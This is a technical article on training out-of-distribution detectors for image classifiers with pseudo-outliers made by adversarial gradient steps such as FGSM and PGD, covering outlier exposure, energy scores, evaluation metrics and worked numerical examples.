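# Making Pseudo-Outliers with Adversarial Gradient Steps to Train Out-of-Distribution Detectors

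## Out-of-distribution detection, outlier exposure and the fast gradient sign method

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble the data a machine-learning model learned from. An image classifier with ten classes assigns every picture to one of them, even when the picture fits none. A detector also judges whether the picture belongs with the training data at all. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all other data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields have developed much the same ideas separately.

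Detectors tend to improve when their training includes examples of what to reject. These are hard to collect because nobody can list in advance what inputs a deployed model will receive. One remedy is to train on pseudo-outliers, which are artificial inputs, or artificial vectors of a network's internal features, that stand in for OOD data. Gradient methods make a pseudo-outlier by taking an existing image, noise sample or feature vector, computing how some loss or score changes with each of its coordinates, and adjusting the coordinates accordingly. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err.

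### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, and no output stands for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. With three classes, a logit 5 above the other two gives a probability of 98.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

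Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem occurs in a very common family of networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the point eventually stays in a single region. Each logit then changes linearly with α, at its own rate, so the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the rest widens without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

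Hein and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image cannot move infinitely far from the data. For images, the evidence of overconfidence comes from experiments like the one with noise. They also show that networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. Overconfidence therefore depends on the architecture and can in principle be avoided.

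### Outlier scores and thresholds

A detector needs an outlier score D(x), a number that should be higher for OOD inputs, and a threshold τ. It labels x as OOD when D(x) ≥ τ. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with its sign reversed:

D(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

A detector can use the classifier's confidence even when that confidence is too high on noise, because only the ordering matters. If noise gets 91% and real digits mostly get more, a threshold between the two still separates most digits from the noise.

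A popular alternative is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as an outlier score:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Large logits make the energy low, and low energy indicates a familiar input. Unlike the softmax, the energy retains the overall level of the logits. For example, if one image has logits of 10, 0 and 0 and another has 5, −5 and −5, their softmax probabilities are identical, because a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image got a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number got a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

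They also connect energy to probability density by treating exp(−E(x)) as an unnormalised density over inputs, so that high energy means an unlikely input. This interpretation is loose because the usual classification loss, like the softmax, stays the same when all the logits of an input shift by the same amount, so it does not fix the level of the energy. Training tends to give familiar inputs low energy but does not guarantee it.

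### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on OOD detection commonly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector gives twenty ID images the scores 1 through 20 and five OOD images the scores 10.5, 25, 30, 35 and 40. There are 100 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The four highest outliers score above all twenty ID images, which gives 80 correctly ordered pairs, and the outlier at 10.5 scores above ten ID images, which gives ten more. The AUROC is therefore 90%. A threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, and one of the five outliers scores below it, so FPR95 is 20%.

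AUROC and FPR95 can change by quite different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, while FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%.

Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. In the example above, catching 95% of five outliers means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 10.5. Ten of the twenty ID images then raise an alarm, and the same detector's FPR95 is 50% instead of 20%. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition, while AUROC is the same under both.

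### Near and far

Researchers call OOD inputs near OOD if they resemble the training data and far OOD if they are very different from it. In the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the near sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), described near sets as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far sets as also differing visibly in style.

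The line between near and far OOD data is partly a convention. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues could not draw the line by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Far sets are not always easier. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MSP does slightly worse on the far sets than on the near ones. A change of style alone does not make an image OOD in this benchmark. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a good system should still accept it. This matters when making outliers by altering training images.

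### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the classifier on outliers directly. The loss has two parts:

average over ID data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)]

The first part is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. The second part is smallest when the network assigns every class the same probability, 1/K, for an outlier x′. The weight λ balances the two parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. Liu and colleagues later proposed a variant that penalizes ID inputs whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another.

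In the original experiments, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of images scraped from the web, from which the researchers removed the CIFAR images. Training with these outliers raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. The training outliers did not have to resemble the outliers used in testing. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis.

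Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives less encouraging results. They used training and test outliers with no classes in common and averaged over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Test outliers | MSP | Energy | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 87.6 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.2 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
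| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 82.5 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 90.9 | 89.0 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

OE helps a lot on the CIFAR sets but hardly at all on ImageNet-200, where it loses a point on far outliers. Its largest gain is on near outliers for CIFAR-100. This may be partly because the training outliers there and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, both consist of ImageNet photographs. Energy and MSP score almost the same on most rows, whereas Liu and colleagues' FPR95 results suggest a much larger difference.

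OE's weakness is that someone has to supply the outliers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls their availability a strong assumption and notes that one must also remove any ID images among them. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were too close to the CIFAR classes. They gave up on finding outliers for the full ImageNet because they could hardly find any that did not overlap with the test sets.

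The choice of outliers also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images barely helped as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and they attributed this to a lack of variety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE improved detection on most test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. In the same experiments, OE lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on ID images with a changed style, such as the blurred dog, which is a serious drawback if the classifier has to work outdoors.

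Artificial outliers would remove the need to collect real ones, but early attempts were discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers. The network soon memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. They also tried outliers from a generative adversarial network, an image generator that learns by competing with a second network. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, these raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The artificial outliers were too easy to tell apart from real images, and gradients offer a way to make harder ones.

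### The fast gradient sign method

Training a network means computing the gradient of a loss L with respect to the weights θ and changing the weights to reduce it. The same backward pass through the network can deliver the gradient with respect to the input x, with the weights held still. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

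x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign lowers the loss instead.

Such a small change can have a large effect because the contributions from each input add up. For example, a linear unit that reads a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers as input. If its weights have size 0.1, shifting each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and change the output by only around 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found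 that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against that explanation, although the method still works.

The step size ε has to be read relative to the scale of the inputs. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, which gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. On ImageNet photographs, an ε of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the step is not the same size as a step of 0.1 on raw pixels.

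### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole length of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the point to the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. This set usually contains all inputs whose coordinates are each within ε of the original's. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and its final values were similar across starting points. This is good evidence that PGD finds about the highest loss that a gradient method can find nearby, though it cannot rule out a rare point with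 much higher loss.

Adversarial training puts such a search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes δ. For each batch, the inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the version of every input with the highest loss. The outer step then holds those inputs fixed and updates the weights to lower their loss. The next batch faces a slightly different network, so the search has to start afresh, and every one of its steps costs an extra pass forward and backward through the network.

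An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that the search is worth the extra computation. Their digit classifier got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. The same kind of model got 17.9% wrong after adversarial training, but 86.2% or 90.4% wrong after training with random noise of the same maximum size, depending on the type of noise. These figures measure classification errors on altered ID images, so experiments on detectors are needed to show whether searched-for outliers also beat random ones.

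### Three uses of the same gradient

Papers on OOD detection use input gradients for three purposes, and the formulas look nearly identical.

Some methods use adversarial gradient steps to make outliers for training. Hein and colleagues start from noise images, run PGD to find nearby noise where the network's confidence is highest, and then train the network to give low confidence there. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, take one FGSM-like step that lowers the energy of artificial images before using them in outlier exposure.

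Gradients can also be used to evaluate a finished detector by attacking it, without changing its weights. The attacker looks for small alterations that make an OOD image pass as ID, or the reverse. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran PGD against a range of detectors for CIFAR-10, and almost all of them did worse than random guessing.

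ODIN, a detector from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, applies a gradient step to every image that arrives at test time, again with fixed weights:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

S is the maximum softmax probability after all logits are divided by a temperature T, such as 1,000. The step raises the network's confidence on any image, but it tends to raise S more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

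That result has not carried over well to other test conditions. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original method chose ε separately for each OOD test set, using images from that set. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images mattered little. But Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tunes on separate images and leaves out two of the original test sets because of obvious image artefacts, and there ODIN reaches an AUROC of 82.9% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, against 88.0% for plain MSP. ODIN also produces no training data, and of the three uses, only the training-time one makes pseudo-outliers.

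## How a gradient step makes a pseudo-outlier

Anyone who makes pseudo-outliers with gradients has to make five choices:

1. the seed, which is the input or feature vector to start from
2. the function whose gradient to follow, such as the energy or a loss
3. the direction, up or down that function
4. the length of the step
5. the target, which is the output the network should learn to give for the result

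Botschen and colleagues, for example, start from about 10,000 images sampled from BigGAN, an image generator. They use gradient steps to lower each image's energy, then train the classifier to give the resulting image equal probabilities for all classes. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, start from collected outliers and use gradient steps to increase the outlier-exposure loss.

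Other methods start from the training data. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, alters a training image with gradient steps that raise the logit of its true class. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, sample new points close to the training data of some toy problems. They then move these points with gradient steps that raise the reconstruction error, which measures how badly a detector reproduces its input after compressing it.

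| Method | Seed | Function and direction | Length | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botschen and colleagues | generated image | energy, down | one sign step of size ε | equal class probabilities |
| Zhu and colleagues | collected outlier | outlier-exposure loss, up | several sign steps, at most ε in total | equal class probabilities |
| Regmi | training image | true-class logit, up | a multiple of the gradient itself | equal class probabilities |
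| Krumbiegel and colleagues | new point near the training data | reconstruction error, up | one sign step of random or tuned size | the label "OOD" |

Another possible target is an extra class. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes a method that perturbs half of its selected outliers with PGD and trains the network to put them in class K + 1.

The training target given to the altered image matters as much as the gradient step. In ordinary adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues also change a training image to increase a loss, but they then train the network to give the result its original label. They call this a heuristic that copies labels from nearby points. An OOD method can make the same change to the same image and train the network to treat the result as an outlier. Which target is right depends on whether the altered image still shows what it showed before.

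### The training loop

All of these methods fit roughly the same loop:

```
for each batch of ID inputs x with labels y:
    s  = a batch of seeds
    g  = gradient of the chosen function at s, weights held fixed
    x' = s + ε · sign(g)      # or minus, to go down
    treat x' as a constant
    loss = classification loss(x, y) + λ · outlier loss(x')
    change the weights to reduce the loss
```

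Methods that take several steps repeat the third and fourth lines, and methods that use the gradient's size as well as its sign leave out the sign function.

Treating x′ as a constant means the weight update leaves out how the pseudo-outlier would move if the weights changed. With sign steps this omission makes little difference, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training therefore cannot account for how the adversary would react to a change in the weights. They tried smoother perturbations, which do allow training to account for this, and found that these regularised the network much less.

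### Outward and inward steps

An outward step moves an ID seed away from the training data. Its main advantage is that it needs no outliers to begin with, but the result may still belong to the seed's class. If a slightly altered dog is still a dog, the loss trains the network to predict "dog" confidently for the original image and equal class probabilities for a nearly identical one. The network can do both only by drawing a boundary between the two images, where there should not be one.

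Krumbiegel and colleagues saw such overlap even in toy problems where they gave the method the gradients of an ideal detector. They also make a more general argument. If every possible input were ID, the procedure would still produce points and label them OOD. Their remedy is to multiply each pseudo-outlier's loss by a weight

w(x) = 1 − p_ID(x) / max(p_ID(x), p_OOD(x))

where p_ID and p_OOD are the densities of the ID data and the pseudo-outliers. The weight is zero wherever ID data are at least as dense as pseudo-outliers, and 0.75 where they are a quarter as dense. This requires density estimates, which are much harder to get for photographs than for toy data.

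Regmi's outward step raises the logit of the true class, so an outward step does not always make the input less familiar to the model. The gradient tends to be largest at the pixels that show the object, so a long enough step destroys those pixels and leaves the background mostly intact. The step is meant to produce an image that no longer shows the object but still gets a high logit for it, which a detector should learn to reject.

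An inward step starts from an outlier and makes it look more familiar to the model. The outlier label usually remains correct. The generated images that Botschen and colleagues show after steps of up to ε = 1.0 still do not resemble the ID data, although their energy tends to be low. However, inward steps have limited coverage. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, every pseudo-outlier stays in a small box around its seed, and regions without seeds get no training signal from nearby points. Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that collected outliers cover the whole boundary between ID and OOD data, since nobody knows in advance which images lie near it. Their steps extend the collected set towards that boundary, but each must start from an outlier already in the set.

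Length matters for both kinds of step. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, describe a trade-off for feature vectors. If the move is too short, the network cannot separate the result from real data, and if it is too long, the result is trivial to reject. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary least and move along those, so the trade-off also exists without gradients.

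### A worked example

As an example, a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 2x₂. The seed is an outlier at (0, −1), and an inward step with ε = 0.5 should lower its energy.

At the seed the logits are 0 and −2, so the energy is

E = −log(e⁰ + e⁻²) = −0.127

The softmax probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The derivative of the energy with respect to a logit is minus that class's probability, and each logit changes twice as fast as its input, so

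∇E = (−2 × 0.881, −2 × 0.119) = (−1.762, −0.238)

Both entries are negative. The step x − ε · sign(∇E) therefore adds 0.5 to each coordinate and gives (0.5, −0.5). The logits are now 1 and −1, and the energy is

E = −log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = −1.127

The energy has fallen by exactly 1, as the gradient at the seed predicts. To first order, a sign step changes a function by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, written ε‖∇E‖₁, which here is 0.5 × (1.762 + 0.238) = 1. The estimate is exact here because both logits rise by the same amount, but it would only be approximate in a real network.

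Next comes the weight update. Liu and colleagues' energy loss, which *On-site Noise Exposure technique for noise-robust machine fault classification* (2023) also uses, penalizes an outlier x′ by

max(0, m − E(x′))²

where m is the energy that outliers should reach. With m = 0, the loss at the new point is 1.127², or 1.27. Suppose that the factors of 2 in the logits are the network's two weights. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes them to about 1.901 and 2.013. Both logits fall at (0.5, −0.5), the second because its input is negative, and the energy there rises from −1.127 to −1.083. Over many updates the network learns to give this region high energy, while the classification loss on ID data limits how far the weights can drift.

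The example also shows a mismatch in Botschen and colleagues' recipe between the step, which follows the energy gradient, and the training loss, which is lowest when the class probabilities are equal. The step from (0, −1) to (0.5, −0.5) leaves the probabilities at 0.881 and 0.119, so the new point is no harder than the seed under that loss. By default, Zhu and colleagues step to increase the same loss that the weight update then reduces. From the same seed, a step of 0.5 reaches (0.5, −1.5), which raises the first class's probability to 0.982 and the outlier-exposure loss from 1.13 to 2.02. The energy falls slightly less than with Botschen and colleagues' step, to −1.018.

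Training the network to give an outlier equal probabilities tends to raise the outlier's energy, because it pulls the largest logit down. But it has no effect if the logits are all equally high, because the loss is already at its minimum. For example, two logits of 10 give an energy of −10.7, which an energy detector scores as very familiar. Real networks change the gaps between logits as well as their overall level, so training can still help despite this mismatch between the loss and the energy score. Botschen and colleagues' detectors did improve.

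### Why a gradient step beats a random one

Let g be the gradient of the score at the seed. A small change δ to the input changes the score by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. A sign step moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that gives every term the same sign, so the total is ε‖g‖₁. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is the largest first-order change possible when no coordinate may move by more than ε.

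If each coordinate instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, the sum is zero on average. Its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A random step therefore typically changes the score less, by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, and half the time it moves the score in the wrong direction.

The factor depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the coordinates. It ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to √d, when all entries have the same size. For a 32×32 colour image, √d is about 55. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show that for a weight vector pointing in a random direction the factor approaches about 0.8√d, or 44 for such an image. They also prove that random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial change by this same factor, up to constants, to alter a linear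 classifier's decision. The result extends to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

The worked example has only two coordinates, so the sign step has a slight advantage over a random step. The sign step lowers the energy by 1, while a random step typically changes it by about 0.89 in either direction.

In high dimensions, drawing many random steps and keeping the best still falls short of the gradient step. The chance that the sum for a random step reaches even ten standard deviations is below one in 10²¹, while one forward and backward pass through the network gives a step that reaches 44. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among all the noisy versions of an input.

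This argument holds only to first order, and for larger steps the network's curvature may matter more than the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, but they studied changes too small to see, and some OOD methods use much larger ones. The argument is also limited because the same ε can have quite different effects on different seeds. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small perturbations can change the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs.

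The argument's other limit is that it concerns only the score. A bigger change in score makes a pseudo-outlier harder for the current network, but does not make it more like the outliers that the detector will receive in use. Only experiments can show whether harder pseudo-outliers train better detectors. In Botschen and colleagues' experiments, the harder pseudo-outliers did better than outliers with random noise.

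### Why pseudo-outliers must be remade

After enough weight updates, the network rejects the old pseudo-outliers, and the direction that most lowers a seed's energy may have changed. In the two-weight example, a single update leaves both signs unchanged, so the next step from the same seed would reach the same point. An image has thousands of coordinates, and many of their signs can flip as the weights change.

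The best evidence that remaking adversarial examples during training matters comes from classification. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a small network to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. They trained one version with ten adversarial copies of the training data, all made in advance from a frozen model, and another with adversarial examples remade throughout training. They then attacked each trained network with new adversarial examples. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 4.45% with the fixed copies and 74.20% with the remade examples. A network with no adversarial training scored 62.75%, much better than the one trained with fixed copies.

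One possible explanation is that the frozen model's perturbations depend on the correct label, so a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. A detector trained on a fixed set of pseudo-outliers could learn a similar shortcut, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' network memorised the noise pattern in its artificial outliers. The collapse to 4.45% is not a reliable forecast for OOD detectors, though, because the data were tabular with only six adjustable inputs, and the task was to keep the right label rather than to reject inputs.

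*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) similarly reports that retraining a network on a stored set of adversarial examples protected it against about 90% of that set, but new examples remained easy to make.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes keeping the perturbed images from one pass through the training data and giving them one more gradient step in the next, instead of starting from scratch. The changes then build up over several passes, though each pass needs only one gradient step per image.

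The quality of fresh pseudo-outliers also depends on the network that supplies the gradient. Regmi warns that early in training the network has not yet learned which pixels matter, so the altered image may not be an outlier. Botschen and colleagues avoid this problem by fine-tuning a classifier that already works. They fine-tune it for ten passes through the data, and most of the improvement comes in the first three.

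## Training images changed by gradients as stand-in outliers

Training images are the most convenient starting points for pseudo-outliers because thousands are already available for every classifier. But an altered image may still belong to its original class, which makes the right training target unclear. Early work used altered images only to tune a finished detector, so it didn't need to choose a target. Later methods trained the classifier on them, at first using labels that gave the original class less certainty and eventually labeling the images as outliers.

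### Tuning a detector on FGSM images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on top of a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. The detector compares the features that the network computes for a new image with those of the training images. At each layer ℓ, they calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these means. The layer's score is

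M_ℓ(x) = max over c of [ −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_c) ]

where f_ℓ(x) is the feature vector of x. Apart from the minus sign, the bracket contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction. For example, a deviation of 2 contributes 4 where the features have a variance of 1, but only 0.04 where they have a variance of 100. Familiar images get a high M, so −M can serve as an outlier score.

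The best layer depends on the outliers, so the detector uses a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, finds the weights that best separate ID images from outliers in a validation set. Lee and colleagues first used real outliers from the dataset that also supplied the test outliers. Since a user may have no such images, the researchers also tried using FGSM copies of ID images instead. The FGSM steps averaged 0.21 to 0.25 in size and cut the CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy from around 94% to between 20% and 24%. The detector uses these copies only to set the layer weights and the size of an ODIN-style step that it applies to every test image, and the classifier never trains on them.

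Lee and colleagues tested 18 combinations of network, training set and test outliers, using two common network designs, DenseNet and ResNet. FPR95 averaged 5.3% with real outliers and 13.8% with FGSM images in their place. Switching to FGSM images changed FPR95 by less than two percentage points in twelve combinations but raised it by more than 20 in five. The table shows examples of both.

| Network | Training data | Test outliers | Tuned on real outliers | Tuned on FGSM images |
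|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 17.5 | 37.8 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 3.6 | 24.2 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 9.1 | 29.7 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 9.1 | 43.4 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 8.1 | 58.1 |

*FPR95 in per cent, from Lee and colleagues.*

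Lee and colleagues conclude that their detector keeps its performance without real outliers and even beats ODIN tuned on real ones. Their FPR95 results contradict the second claim in three of the 18 combinations, all with house numbers as the outliers. In the last row of the table, for instance, ODIN tuned on real outliers gets 37.3%. But the comparison is a little unfair to FGSM images, because few users could tune on outliers from the same dataset they will face.

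Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, repeated the comparison with more test sets, including textures and artificial noise. The Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 was 18.9% after tuning on real outliers and 23.0% after tuning on FGSM images. Their own detector, Igeood, replaces the Mahalanobis distance with the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Its average FPR95 was 7.1% with real outliers and 20.5% with FGSM images. Tuning accounts for only part of this gap, because the version that uses real outliers also includes the estimated mean and spread of their features in its score, while the FGSM version does not.

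The choice of real outliers also matters. When Gomes and colleagues restricted Igeood to the logits and tuned it on each of nine datasets in turn, its average FPR95 ranged from 28% to 37%.

### Keeping the class with less certainty

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) trained the network to predict an altered image's original class, but with less certainty than for an unaltered image.

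An ordinary classifier outputs a single set of class probabilities. A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities π₁, …, π_K. Its density is proportional to

π₁^(α₁−1) · π₂^(α₂−1) · … · π_K^(α_K−1)

and the network computes the parameters from its logits as α_c = exp(f_c(x)). The average probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is the softmax formula again. The sum itself determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. It also determines the energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum. The training target of a Prior Network therefore fixes the energy of an image, whereas the ordinary classification loss leaves it free.

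The target has a parameter of β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. Malinin and Gales set β to 100 for natural images and to 1 for adversarial ones. In separate experiments with real outliers, they set β to 0 for the outliers, which makes all sets of probabilities equally likely. With ten classes, these targets work out as follows:

| Image | β | Highest average class probability | Energy | Mutual information |
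|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 100 | 91.8% | −4.70 | 0.03 |
| adversarial | 1 | 18.2% | −2.40 | 0.34 |
| real outlier | 0 | 10.0% | −2.30 | 0.37 |

Malinin and Gales use mutual information as their outlier score. It is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual sets, and it is high when the distribution includes sets that favour different classes. The target for an adversarial image scores almost the same as the target for a real outlier, with only a slight preference for the correct class remaining.

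The loss is the reverse KL divergence:

KL[ network's Dirichlet ‖ target Dirichlet ]

A KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and swapping the two changes the result. The original Prior Networks used the forward order, which can make an image look like an outlier when classes overlap. If the image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the average target has a separate peak for each, and the network spreads its distribution out to cover both. The reverse order averages the targets' parameters instead. In a three-class problem, the targets (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) average to (51, 51, 1), which has one narrow peak halfway between the two classes. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the reverse order had a classification error of 7.5%, compared with 14.7% for the original order.

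To make an adversarial image, Malinin and Gales pick a wrong class at random and take one FGSM step that moves the network's output towards the target for that class. The step size varies randomly, so some copies barely differ from their seeds. The averaging also helps with these copies. The adversarial part of the loss has a weight of 30, so if the network gives the same output for a seed and its copy, the best β for the pair is (100 + 30 × 1) / 31, or about 4.

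These experiments don't show whether adversarial images help a Prior Network detect natural outliers. The good results on natural outliers, such as an AUROC of 98.2% on house numbers for a CIFAR-10 network, come from networks trained on real outliers. The networks trained on FGSM images were tested only against adversarial attacks. After 1,000 attack steps on CIFAR-10, 25% of attacks on these networks both changed the prediction and escaped detection, compared with 50% for the other networks.

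Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, let the target depend on how much the image has changed. For a change δ to an image of class y, the target probabilities are

λ(δ) · (1 for class y, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ(δ)) / K

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any coordinate and ε is the maximum that the search allows. An unaltered image keeps its ordinary label, and an image altered by ε gets equal probabilities for all classes. With ρ = 10, the value that Stutz and colleagues used, the target fades quickly. In a ten-class problem, the correct class gets 41% when the largest change is a tenth of ε, and barely more than 10% when it is half of ε.

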